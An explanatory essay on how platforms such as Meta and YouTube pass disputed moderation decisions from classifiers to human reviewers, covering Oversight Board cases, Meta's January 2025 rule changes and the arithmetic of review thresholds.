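# Content moderation escalation: how platforms hand value judgments to people at scale

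## How platforms pass disputed posts to people

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, takes down or restricts. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions. A program called a classifier scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. If the score is above a high threshold or below a low one, the platform acts without asking a person. Uncertain posts go to human reviewers, and a few of those go on to specialists, executives or an outside appeal body. Moving a post to a higher level of human review, with more context or discretion, is called escalation. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), classifiers now screen posts first on almost all major social media platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals or label training data.

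Some of the decisions that reach people are value judgments about what a platform ought to allow, which the facts about a post do not settle on their own. Moderation is probably the largest working system in which software defers value judgments to people, passing them on instead of making them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs the best-documented version, mainly because the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear outside appeals, publishes what it learns about each case.

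### One poem, from flag to ruling

In January 2025, days before a protest march in Buenos Aires, an Instagram user posted a poem as a carousel of eight images. The poem attacks the government of President Javier Milei and the apathy of people who think its policies won't affect them. The second image suggests that the reader may feel safe because they are not a "puto, trava, woman, retiree or a student". The first two words are slurs for gay men and trans women, though activists in Argentina have also reclaimed them. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, a ruling from later that year, describes what happened next.

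Meta's policy team, which writes, interprets and changes the rules, bans content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It makes exceptions for people who condemn or report a slur, use it to refer to themselves, or use it in an empowering way. Since January 2025, these exceptions have applied only where the speaker's intent is clear.

A day after the poem went up, Meta's automated systems flagged the second image, which no user had reported. They missed the fourth image, which contained one of the two slurs. Software at this stage can remove a post, leave it up or send it to a person. Here it sent only the second image to a queue, the ranked list of posts waiting for human review. Meta assigns reviews partly by skill. For example, a post that may contain bullying goes to a team with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024).

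A first-line reviewer opened the image and could see only the second of the eight images. First-line reviewers, who usually work for a contractor, apply written rules to a stream of posts. They may leave a post up, remove it or escalate it, but have little freedom to interpret. Meta told the Board that it does not ask these reviewers to infer what a speaker intends, because guessing at intent invites bias and uneven enforcement. They may consider intent that is plain from the content itself, such as when a writer says outright that they denounce the slur, but poems seldom do that. The reviewer saw two listed slurs, no denunciation and no sign that the words were part of a poem, so it is hard to see what would have prompted an escalation. The reviewer removed the image, and Meta put a strike on the user's account.

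The user appealed the same day, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. The Board thought it "virtually impossible" for a reviewer to decide correctly without seeing the whole carousel. It also conceded that showing reviewers everything could slow them down. That matters to a company that plans staffing around handle time, the average time a reviewer spends or may spend on one decision.

Specialist teams sit above the first-line reviewers and may weigh context and grant exceptions. Some rules are escalation-only, meaning nobody below these teams may apply them. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* gives the example of the newsworthiness allowance, under which Meta leaves up a post that breaks a rule because the public has an interest in seeing it. On paper, review by Meta's policy experts comes before an outside appeal, but neither reviewer had escalated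 the poem, so it reached the experts only after the user had appealed to the Board and the Board had selected the case. The experts looked at all eight images, considered them against current Argentine politics, and decided that the slurs served to condemn the government. They restored the image and lifted the strike.

Panels of five Board members decide cases, and a majority of the full Board must approve each decision. Meta must follow the Board's decision on the post under review. The Board can also recommend changes to rules and tools, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt. In this case, the Board considered the user's statement, Meta's answers to its questions, public comments and advice from linguists. It overturned the original removal and recommended that reviewers see every image in a carousel before deciding.

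Meta has kept making the same mistake. In September 2025 a Brazilian user posted a carousel honouring older lesbian couples, and Meta removed one of the images. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* records that the removed image contained no slur and that the reclaimed word was in two of the other images. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) lists five more wrongly removed posts, including a Greek drag queen's podcast clip and a video about a Dalit revolutionary in India. Meta restored all of them only after the Board had raised them. Because the Board chooses its cases, they show that the error recurs but not how common it is.

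### Facts, rules and values

A reviewer could be unsure about the poem in different ways. They might not know the facts, such as what "trava" means in Buenos Aires, who is speaking, or what the other seven images contain. More information settles this kind of doubt.

A post can also be disputed because it is unclear what the rule covers. Meta's internal guidance describes condemnation as denouncing or challenging the use of a slur or hateful conduct, but the poem denounces a government and its indifferent citizens, so it was unclear whether the exception for condemnation applied. The Board admitted that the post did not fit neatly into any one exception, but it read the exceptions broadly enough to cover the post. Someone with authority over the rule can settle this kind of question by ruling on it.

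Disagreement about values is about what the rule should be. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) dealt with an Instagram post that displayed insults for effeminate men in order to reclaim them. Groups the Board consulted pointed out that some audiences may still hear a reclaimed word as a slur, whatever the speaker meant. Two people can agree on what a post means and what the rule says, and still disagree about whether the speaker's purpose should outweigh the listener's injury. Neither is missing information, and they would learn only what Meta has chosen from an official reading of the current rule. Only disagreement about values therefore calls for a value judgment in the full sense.

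Disputes about values are hard to separate from doubts about what a rule means. When a rule's writers never imagined a case, choosing how to read the rule partly means choosing what it should be. By reading "condemn" generously, the Board both interpreted the rule and helped decide what it should be. Moral disputes may not account for most hard posts, either. In a talk covered in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early rules, divided moderation into establishing values and classifying content, and thought classification was much harder. His example was breastfeeding photographs, which people struggle to sort even when they agree that a platform should allow them.

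Meta's process handles all of these doubts in the same way. A classifier's score measures how likely a violation is, and a middling score looks the same whether the doubt comes from an unfamiliar word or a contested norm. A reviewer's decision gives nearly as little information, because Meta does not require moderators to record their reasons. Five moderators reviewed the Arabic post in turn. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld that removal. All five were fluent in Arabic, so a simple language gap is an unlikely explanation, but nobody can say whether they misread the exception, overlooked the caption or disagreed about reclaiming slurs. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to flag it for internal review.

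This uniformity is partly deliberate. Ellen Silver, then Facebook's vice president of operations, wrote in *Hard Questions* in 2018 that the company wanted to keep personal perspectives out of the process entirely, so that in theory two people reviewing the same post would always make the same decision. When they didn't, she attributed the difference to policies that were not prescriptive enough. The goal is defensible, since whether a post stays up should not depend on which reviewer sees it. But this approach treats a disagreement about values as a flaw in how the rule is written, and the usual response is to write a more detailed rule.

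Academic models often make a similar assumption. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study when an algorithm should pass a post to a limited pool of reviewers, and they assume that a reviewer observes the post's true cost. This simplification is tolerable when the doubt is about facts, but when values are contested, there may be no true cost to observe.

Experiments suggest that separating different kinds of doubt would help somewhat. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the toxicity of online comments, and measured separately how ambiguous each comment was to individual raters and how much the raters disagreed. Extra context cut ambiguity by 25.7% in the most ambiguous tenth of comments, and guidelines written after group deliberation cut disagreement by 11.2% in the most disputed tenth. However, adding context to every comment raised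 disagreement by 3.54%. The method also doesn't separate disagreement caused by unclear instructions from disagreement caused by clashing values.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to detect value disagreements more directly. They prompted five copies of a language model with different outlooks, such as preventing harm or protecting speech, and had them judge 1,000 items that human annotators had already rated for hate speech. Human disagreement was highest, at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. It was 0.73 when their reasons differed too. Wawer and Chudziak conclude that escalation should depend on the pattern of disagreement as well as its size, but they are cautious about what the pattern means. For example, when one comment accused unnamed people of "destroying everything we built", raters may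 have weighed political speech against harm differently, or they may not have known whom the comment was about.

### How many decisions

Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day around 2021 and 2022. The Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. These mistakes can be false positives, where Meta removes a post its rules allow, or false negatives, where it leaves up a post its rules forbid.

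The 99% figure was hypothetical, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published as the company prepared to hand more of this work to language models, gives measured ones. Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and less than 0.1% by mistake. Precision, the share of removals that a later check finds correct, was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. For every 100 billion posts, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals in the quarter, or about 1.1 million a day. Meta's volume was some multiple of 100 billion and its error rate was below 0.1%, so the Board's figure of a million a day looks like the right order of magnitude.

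These measures depend on human judgment too. Precision counts a removal as correct if it follows Meta's rules, even if the rule is contested. The nearest measure of missed violations is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to posts that break a rule. Prevalence rose that quarter for nudity and graphic violence, and on Facebook for bullying. Meta attributed this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how people labelled the samples. The overturn rate, the share of re-examined decisions that reviewers reverse, covers only decisions chosen for re-examination. In February 2022 it was about 80% for one stream of posts that a ranking program had picked for a second look, so it should not be read as the error rate of the whole system.

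Platforms have few human reviewers for the number of posts they handle. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023, 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which comes to four million posts a month for each reviewer. Only some reviewers have the discretion to apply context-dependent rules. When Meta briefed the Oversight Board, its cross-check program, which adds a layer of review before enforcement, was escalating about 0.01% of the content identified for enforcement to these reviewers. At 100 million enforcement attempts a day, that is around 10,000 posts a day.

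### A precedent for AI systems that ask

One proposal for AI systems that face morally unclear choices is that they abstain and ask people. Platforms have done a version of this for years, with queues and limited staff. On the technical side, Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, considers how a system might detect that its training examples fit more than one plausible idea of what the user meant. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models differ in when they act on their own answer and when they pass the decision to a human. Several writers directly compare AI governance with moderation. Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, observes that the Oversight Board already does some of the weighing of contested values that the AI company Anthropic expects of its model Claude. Yoshino and Lemos (2026),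 in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, grant that moderation differs from AI governance but think many of the structural principles carry over. All three writers sit on the Board, so they have some stake in its serving as a model. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, are more critical. They want AI models to be able to flag cases where they are unsure how to apply their own rules, with a human-staffed court inside the company choosing which to decide. They call the Board perhaps the closest analogy and largely a failure, with fewer than 250 cases in five years. They expect an AI court to do better because developers could train a model on the reasoning in each ruling and so apply it to many different cases, whereas a Board ruling on a post extends only to identical content in a parallel context.

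## Writing the rules reviewers apply, and changing them

The reviewer who removed the Argentine poem was applying a rule that Meta's policy team had written for people with little time or context. The team writes such rules in layers. Its Hateful Conduct policy starts from a belief that people speak more freely when they "don't feel attacked on the basis of who they are". This is close to a statement about dignity, and nobody could apply it to a post in under a minute, because it depends on how strangers feel. The next layer specifies acts instead. According to the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a post breaks the policy only if it contains a listed kind of attack, such as a call for exclusion, and directs it at people because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or gender identity.

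Reviewers also get guidance that Meta doesn't publish. Platformer published some of it in a January 2025 news report, *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*. The excerpts consist of questions with yes-or-no answers, followed by sample posts. One question is whether insults about mental illness break the rules when they target people for their gender or sexual orientation. The answer is no, and the samples include "Women are crazy" and "Gays are not normal". A reviewer can quickly compare a new post with these samples without having to work out what dignity requires.

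This detail helps produce the uniform decisions that Facebook wanted from its reviewers. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018), Monika Bickert, the company's head of policy, called its approach "extremely prescriptive". Facebook then had more than 7,500 reviewers working in over 40 languages. According to Jmore's *How Facebook Monitors Harmful Content* (2018), The New York Times found that these reviewers had to sort posts into three tiers of severity and remember six "designated dehumanizing comparisons", such as comparing Jews to rats. A list like this can't cover every dehumanizing comparison people might invent.

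When a list won't work, the policy team looks for a fact that can stand in for the value judgment. Reviewers can't see whether the target of a post feels bullied, so for some kinds of bullying Meta acts only if a private adult who is the target reports the post personally. In one of the Board's two cases, a woman had filmed herself confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom. Nine users reported the video, but the transgender woman wasn't one of them. Meta told the Board that the caption, which called her male, would have broken the bullying rules if she had reported it herself.

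The other case involved a different proxy, this one for public-figure status. Meta protects public figures less than private people, and counts athletes as public figures once a set number of news articles mention them. Minors keep the extra protection unless they have "engaged with" their fame. Meta decided that a teenage transgender runner had done so because she had once spoken to a school newspaper. The Board thought this was too little evidence, but a majority reached the same classification because she had chosen to compete in a state championship.

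### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which define violations in advance, from standards, which state an aim and leave the judgment to the person deciding the case. Platforms mostly give first-line reviewers rules. The best-known example of how this can go wrong is a training slide that the news organisation ProPublica obtained in 2017. It had a question about which group Facebook protected: female drivers, black children or white men (Fortune, 2017). The correct answer was white men, because race and sex were protected traits, age and driving were not, and adding an unprotected trait to a protected one cancelled the protection. Reviewers who had learned the rule would consistently give an answer that hardly anyone would defend. Bickert told ProPublica that the policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes" and attributed this to applying one set of policies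 worldwide.

The bathroom video shows how much can depend on the form of an instruction. Suppose the value is that nobody should be shut out of public life because of who they are. A standard might tell reviewers to remove posts that, read in context, try to exclude people this way. Meta's narrower rule bans calls for exclusion, which cover denying people access to physical or online spaces and to social services, and lists exceptions.

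A reviewer applying the rule looks for a call for exclusion. The woman filming asks the transgender woman why she is there and says that she pays a lot of money to be safe in the bathroom. The caption asks why "this" is tolerated. Nobody tells the transgender woman to leave, so the video stays up. Meta and a majority of the Board reasoned this way, with the majority relying on the plain definition of a call for exclusion. A minority read the same rule more like a standard. It considered the questions alongside the caption's description of a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and concluded that the post's purpose was to exclude transgender women from bathrooms and from society.

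Each side identified a real drawback. If the rule covers only explicit calls, anyone who knows it can evade it by phrasing a demand as a question. But the Board members disagreed even with the full post, Meta's answers to their questions and hundreds of public comments, so thousands of reviewers working from the standard would presumably disagree far more often.

Better drafting helps only up to a point. Jeffrey Howard, an ethicist who has advised Meta, said in a discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #164 Strengthening content moderation through expert input* (2024) that in some policy areas every candidate rule covers either too much or too little, which he thought happened "quite a lot" in moderation. He also pointed out that many drafting questions, such as whether a ban on praising violence should exempt justified self-defence, are normative and can't be answered by social science.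 The Oversight Board dealt with an overbroad rule when it reviewed two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* says the posts broke a rule on hateful ideologies, but a majority of the Board thought they should stay up.

### Deciding by comparison with past cases

A platform can also ask reviewers which earlier decisions a new post resembles. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared this approach with written guidelines. Software retrieved the 15 past cases with the text most similar to the new post. A person or a language model then marked each case as a precedent or not applicable, and the outcomes of the chosen precedents determined the decision.

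They had 35 members of three Reddit communities decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 crowd workers from two demographic groups rate how toxic posts were. Accuracy meant agreement with what the community or group had decided. In four of the five groups, people using precedents were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate than people using guidelines. Language models gained 20.8 to 32.9 points in the same four groups. The exception was the Reddit forum AmItheAsshole, where moderators tended to be lenient about ambiguous comments anyway. With so few participants, the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

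After choosing precedents, the participants also gave their own verdict, which didn't have to follow the precedents. In the four groups that had gained, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from guidelines. Seeing similar cases apparently did little unless the cases determined the decision. Platforms that include sample posts in their guidance only as illustrations may therefore gain little from them, especially since the samples in a manual are fixed in advance, while Chen and Zhang retrieved new ones for every decision.

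The experiment measured success by agreement with earlier decisions, so it can't show whether those decisions were good. Relying on precedent preserves a community's past judgments, including ones it might want to revise. It also requires a stock of past cases, which people must first decide by another method. Chen and Zhang expect communities to combine cases with rules.

### What reviewers do when doubt remains

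With any of these methods, reviewers will be unsure about some posts and still have to decide. A default tells them what to do in those cases, and it can matter more than the rule it supplements.

In March 2022 the New York Times reported on a Facebook training document that told reviewers to "err on the side of an adult" when the age of a person in a sexual image was unclear (extract in Keller, 2022, *Meta's content moderation allegedly misclassifies some cases of child sexual abuse*). Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, confirmed the policy and said it came from concern for the privacy of people who post sexual images of adults, as The Independent reported in *Facebook could be letting inappropriate pictures of children through moderation, report alleges*. The policy also reflected a worry about accusing innocent people of a serious crime.

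If a reviewer classifies the person in an image as a child, Meta reports the image to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse that refers images to law enforcement. If the reviewer classifies the person as an adult, Engadget noted, the most that may happen is that Facebook removes the image, so wrongly classifying a child as an adult probably ends any chance of an investigation. Reviewers objected to the practice and executives defended it. The reviewers interviewed for an earlier California Law Review article, which The Verge Today quoted, all personally disagreed with a policy they called "bumping up". Apple, Snap and TikTok handled such images differently, according to PetaPixel's *Two Separate Reports Scrutinize Facebook's Policies and Algorithm* (2022).

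Such a default implies a view about how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that the person is a child, M the harm of missing an abused child and F the harm of a false report. Reporting does less expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or when p is above F/(F + M). Someone who thinks a missed child is nine times as bad as a false report should report at anything over 10%. Someone who chooses "adult" at even odds is treating a false report as at least as bad as a missed child. There may be reasons to lean somewhat that way, since false reports also use up investigators' time and there are so many reports. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million to the Center in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But how to weigh the two harms is a value judgment, and the instruction hid it from the reviewers by presenting it as a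 factual question about somebody's age.

A single policy can also set opposite defaults for unclear cases. Meta told the Board that it leaves up indirect or ambiguous attacks because removing them would interfere with discussion of ideas. Yet it removes a slur when the writer's intent is unclear, as it did with the Argentine poem. As a result, uncertainty can keep a hostile speaker's post up but get a poet's or drag performer's post removed. By contrast, Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, told the Washington Examiner, in *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'*, that the Board presumes "a good and reasonable use" of slurs, and that no rule could capture every way people use them.

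### Meta's changes of January 2025

Platforms often revise their rules. In 2018 Bickert gave some ordinary reasons: outside advice, changes in how people use language, and gaps in a policy. Meta announced a much larger revision on 7 January 2025.

Meta began to allow "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, and deleted its ban on statements that a protected group doesn't exist. In *Meta's recent changes to its Hateful Conduct Community Standards place marginalised groups*, Sharma (2025) found from the change log that Meta had removed several items from its list of dehumanizing speech, including references to women as household objects, Black people as farm equipment and transgender people as "it". Users could now argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and for keeping gay people out of them on religious grounds. Meta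 also cut a sentence from its rationale about how hate speech creates intimidation and may promote offline violence, but kept its bans on Holocaust denial and blackface, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*.

Platformer noticed that the policy still contained an unqualified promise to remove dehumanizing speech, while the new guidance listed a post calling a trans person "an it" as allowed. Reviewers applying a standard might have treated the post as covered by the general promise, but reviewers who work from rules and examples follow the example.

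Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided on sweeping changes after visiting Donald Trump, then president-elect, over Thanksgiving. Isaac, Frenkel and Conger report in *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Sprint to Remake Meta for the Trump Era* that he worked them out in six weeks with no more than a dozen close advisers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) names the policy executives Joel Kaplan and Kevin Martin and the communications head David Ginsberg among those advisers. Meta normally takes months over such changes and invites employees and civic leaders to comment, but this news surprised even people on its policy and integrity teams. On 17 December, during those six weeks, a member of Meta's stakeholder engagement team appeared on a panel with Howard and explained how the company consults experts.

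Zuckerberg's public explanation, in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), was that Meta should "get back to our roots around free expression" after years in which governments and the media had pushed for censorship. He called the restrictions on topics like immigration and gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse" and cited the recent elections. He also promised to reduce errors by having Meta search only for the most serious violations and wait for user reports on the rest.

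Meta estimated in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 had been mistakes, and said it had since halved mistakes in the United States. By the second quarter, the reduction was more than 75%, measured weekly, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Removals also fell. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

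Prevalence stayed roughly flat for most kinds of violation in the first half of the year. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the first quarter, later reached 0.19–0.20%, and then fell to 0.15–0.16% at the end of the year. Changes in how reviewers labelled samples explain part of that rise, but Meta acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes had caused an increase in the second quarter. It adjusted its guidance in response.

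These numbers are less informative about hateful content than they seem. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, objected that the January changes also altered what Meta counts as a violation. A post calling gay people mentally ill counted towards prevalence in December but not in February, however many people saw it. The fall in hate speech removals is also hard to interpret, because the narrower rule, the higher thresholds and the reliance on user reports all reduce removals, and Meta hasn't published figures that separate their effects.

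The Oversight Board first responded in April, saying that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without disclosing any prior assessment of their effects on human rights. It asked Meta to assess those effects, report on them every six months and drop the word "transgenderism" from the policy. On the assessment, Meta first replied in its *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) that it was "assessing feasibility". The Board did welcome one part of the revision, which stated publicly that users could call for excluding transgender people from sports. Meta's internal guidance had already allowed this.

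### YouTube's exception and Meta's rule on QAnon and Antifa

YouTube loosened its rules at about the same time but told only its moderators. The New York Times revealed the change in June 2025, in an article that The Star also ran as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025). YouTube had long made exceptions for rule-breaking videos with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value. It had removed videos in the public interest if a quarter of their content broke the rules, but on 18 December 2024 it raised that limit to half. For a three-hour political podcast, the allowance rose from 45 minutes to 90. The public-interest category is broad and includes discussion of elections, ideologies, race, gender, sexuality, abortion, immigration and censorship.

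YouTube's training material told moderators to avoid restricting a video when its "freedom of expression value may outweigh harm risk". Moderators who had doubts about a video were to refer it to their superiors instead of removing it. Facebook's instruction about age settled doubts immediately, while YouTube's left the decision to someone more senior, which gave that person more work.

Moderators also got worked examples. One video falsely claimed that Covid vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube kept it up because it discussed current news about the US health secretary and didn't explicitly advise against vaccination. In a South Korean video more than three hours long, a commentator imagined the country's former president under a guillotine. YouTube judged the risk of harm low, partly because execution by guillotine was "not feasible". These examples show moderators how to weigh newsworthiness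 against harm. They are closer to precedents than to applications of a rule, since neither decision follows from a limit of half a video.

A YouTube spokesperson, Nicole Bell, said that the definition of public interest is "always evolving" and that the company updates its exceptions to match. YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier, so it was still enforcing its rules. But the effect of the looser exception is hard to judge without knowing how many such videos people uploaded.

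In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, "when combined with content-level threat signals". It also moved its enforcement against conspiracy networks that inspire violence into its policy on violence and incitement. A reference to either movement isn't enough for removal, and the decision depends on what counts as a threat signal, which Meta doesn't define in the announcement. Meta described the change as part of an effort to "streamline" a definition, but it also moves the judgment from who people support to what else is in their post.

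### What happens after a rule changes

When a platform changes a policy, many of the labels its classifiers learned from become wrong, because people assigned them under the previous rule. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, measured this effect at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Twenty expert moderators had labelled 50,000 posts at four levels of risk. The posts came from a category the company calls male-female opposition, meaning content that sets men and women against each other. A policy revision that added exemptions changed the correct label on 10,000 of the posts. The average precision of a fine-tuned language model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and the share of each category it caught fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

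Lu and colleagues propose keeping the policy outside the model, in a library of past cases. Their system finds the 16 cases most similar to a new post, takes a vote among those that are close enough, and sends the post to a person if none are. After the revision, they changed the labels in the library without retraining the models, and average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. Relabeling still takes judgment, and the library held 40,000 cases, so about 8,000 needed new labels if the changes were spread evenly. A rival system with an editable library still dropped to 66.0%, possibly because it also relied on a classifier fine-tuned on the old policy.

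Human reviewers have to unlearn the old rules too, and they may get little notice. Meta announced its new rules on a Tuesday, and Platformer reported that staff and contractors began to learn what they would mean in practice two days later. Retraining reviewers also shifts measured prevalence, as it did at Meta in late 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether a rule change is working.

What happens to a user's post can depend on when Meta reviews it. Meta applies its current rules to everything on its platforms, including posts made before a rule became stricter. When a rule is loosened, old posts that are still up benefit, but a post that Meta removed in December 2024 stays down unless somebody appeals or Meta looks again. Two people could have posted the same sentence on the same day and had different results because a reviewer reached one of the posts before 7 January 2025. A rule change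 can also alter who decides. Before January 2025, only teams above the first line could allow calls to exclude transgender people from bathrooms. Afterwards Meta told every reviewer to leave such posts up, so the decision no longer went to people with some discretion.

### Correction or pressure

Supporters of Meta's changes thought the company was correcting its mistakes. FIRE, an American free speech group, said the changes closely matched its own recommendations. The EFF, which campaigns for digital rights, welcomed Meta's admission that automated enforcement had gone wrong, whatever the motive, and pointed out that the victims included LGBTQ+ users. In *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes That Transcend Politics*, published by Tech Policy Press, a former member of Meta's content policy team accepted that politics had played a part but thought the changes fitted what Zuckerberg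 had said about free expression as early as 2019.

Critics saw the change as Meta protecting itself. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a few weeks before the announcement, Brendan Carr, the incoming chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, had accused Meta of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and raised the possibility of a government review. Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Ben Leiner, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, told Ortutay that the change was a way to win favour with the new administration and cut the cost of moderation. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, made a similar commercial argument about platforms generally, that they spend less on moderation and keep more content online for people to engage with. Current and former Meta employees and advisers told Isaac and colleagues that the shift both adapted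 to the new politics and expressed Zuckerberg's own views.

The two readings fit different parts of what Meta did. Raising thresholds and switching off inaccurate classifiers would correct errors under almost any set of values, and the fall in mistakes supports that reading. The new permissions are harder to describe as corrections, because no audit against Meta's rules could have found that the ban on calling gay people mentally ill was itself a mistake. That required a value judgment, which a small group made in private just after an election.

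The permissions were also selective. Meta allowed allegations of mental illness only when they targeted gender or sexual orientation. The EFF had hoped that lighter enforcement would apply evenly, beyond "hot-button U.S. political topics", but in the same month Meta narrowed the slur exceptions that might have allowed the Argentine poem.

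## Choosing which posts a person sees

Reviewers can read only a tiny share of what people post, so software decides which posts they see. In the simplest design, the software scores how likely each post is to break the rules, removes posts that score above one threshold, leaves up those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Where to set the thresholds depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, how much a review costs and how often reviewers are wrong.

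### Setting the two thresholds

Suppose a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 1, a missed violation as a loss of 4 and a review as a loss of 0.1, in the same arbitrary units. Suppose also that reviewers get 10% of posts wrong, whether or not the post breaks the rule. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule.

If a post has probability p of breaking the rule, leaving it up has an expected loss of 4p, because wrongly leaving a post up counts as a loss of 4. Removing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, because wrongly removing a post counts as a loss of 1. Asking a reviewer has a fixed loss of 0.1 for the review, plus a 10% chance of whichever mistake is possible, so the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.1 × (4p + 1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.3p.

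Without reviewers, the platform should remove every post with p above 0.2, where the expected loss from leaving it up, 4p, equals the expected loss from removing it, 1 − p. With reviewers, the platform can also ask a person, at an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.3p. That is less than the loss from leaving the post up when p is above about 0.05, and less than the loss from removing it when p is below about 0.62. A person should therefore see posts with p between about 0.05 and 0.62.

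If reviewers get 20% of posts wrong, asking costs 0.3 + 0.6p and the band shrinks to between 0.09 and 0.44. The same calculation gives the thresholds for other error rates:

| Reviewers' error rate | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At about 44% the band closes, and the platform does best never to ask.

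The upper threshold falls much faster than the lower one rises. Suppose a post has a 70% chance of breaking the rule and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time. Automatic removal is right 70% of the time and the reviewer 90%, yet removal has the lower expected loss, at 0.30 against 0.41. Most of the loss from review comes from the 7% of cases in which the reviewer restores a real violation, each counted as a loss of 4. Removal would have a slightly lower expected loss even if the review itself added nothing to the total. Deferring to fallible reviewers is therefore worthwhile only when their mistakes do less expected harm than the software's, even if the reviewers are more accurate.

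The more accurate reviewers are, the more posts it makes sense to send them. For example, Meta's reviewers would presumably make fewer mistakes if they saw every image in a carousel, and Meta could then justify sending them posts that its software now removes by itself.

The example assumes that reviewers have the same error rate on every post, but they probably make more mistakes on the difficult posts inside the band. It also takes the costs as given, although choosing them is a value judgment, as was Facebook's choice of a default on age. If a missed violation cost 1 instead of 4, the band would run from 0.2 to 0.8, and the post with a 70% chance of breaking the rule would go to a person.

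### What a score predicts

This arithmetic works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the posts it scores at 0.7 break the rule. A classifier can be well calibrated on the kinds of posts it was trained on and badly calibrated on others.

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and ran it on Reddit comments. Only 58% of the Reddit comments it scored above 0.93 were toxic. With the costs above, a post with a 58% chance of breaking the rule should go to a reviewer, but a platform that treated the scores as probabilities would have removed all of these comments automatically. When the team tried a version of the model on a live Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged so many harmless comments.

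Platforms can fix poor calibration by checking scores against fresh labels, but those labels come from reviewers. Meta trains its technology on every decision its reviewers make, so a score of 0.95 means roughly that a reviewer applying the current rule to what is on the screen would almost certainly call the post a violation. The score doesn't measure whether people think the rule is right or whether the reviewer could see enough to judge the post.

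Two reviewers in turn removed an image from the Argentine poem. A classifier trained on decisions like theirs should predict removal with confidence, and that prediction would count as a success in a calibration check against reviewers' labels. Similarly, Meta's rules have allowed the sentence "Gays are not normal" since January 2025, so a well-trained classifier should correctly predict with confidence that Meta allows it, even though the subject divides people bitterly.

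The way a platform records labels can also hide disagreement. Suppose 60 out of 100 reviewers would remove a certain kind of post. If the platform has several people label each training example and keeps only the majority verdict, most of the recorded labels will be "remove", and with enough labellers per example, nearly all of them will be. The classifier then learns to be close to certain that such posts should be removed, although 40 of the 100 reviewers would not remove them.

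A two-threshold system therefore sends people the posts on which it can't predict their decision. Some disputes about values fall between the thresholds because reviewers disagree with each other. Others never reach a person because it's clear how the rule applies, and people disagree only about whether the rule is right. Finding those would require another signal, such as how much individual reviewers' labels vary or the conflicting model outlooks that Wawer and Chudziak tested.

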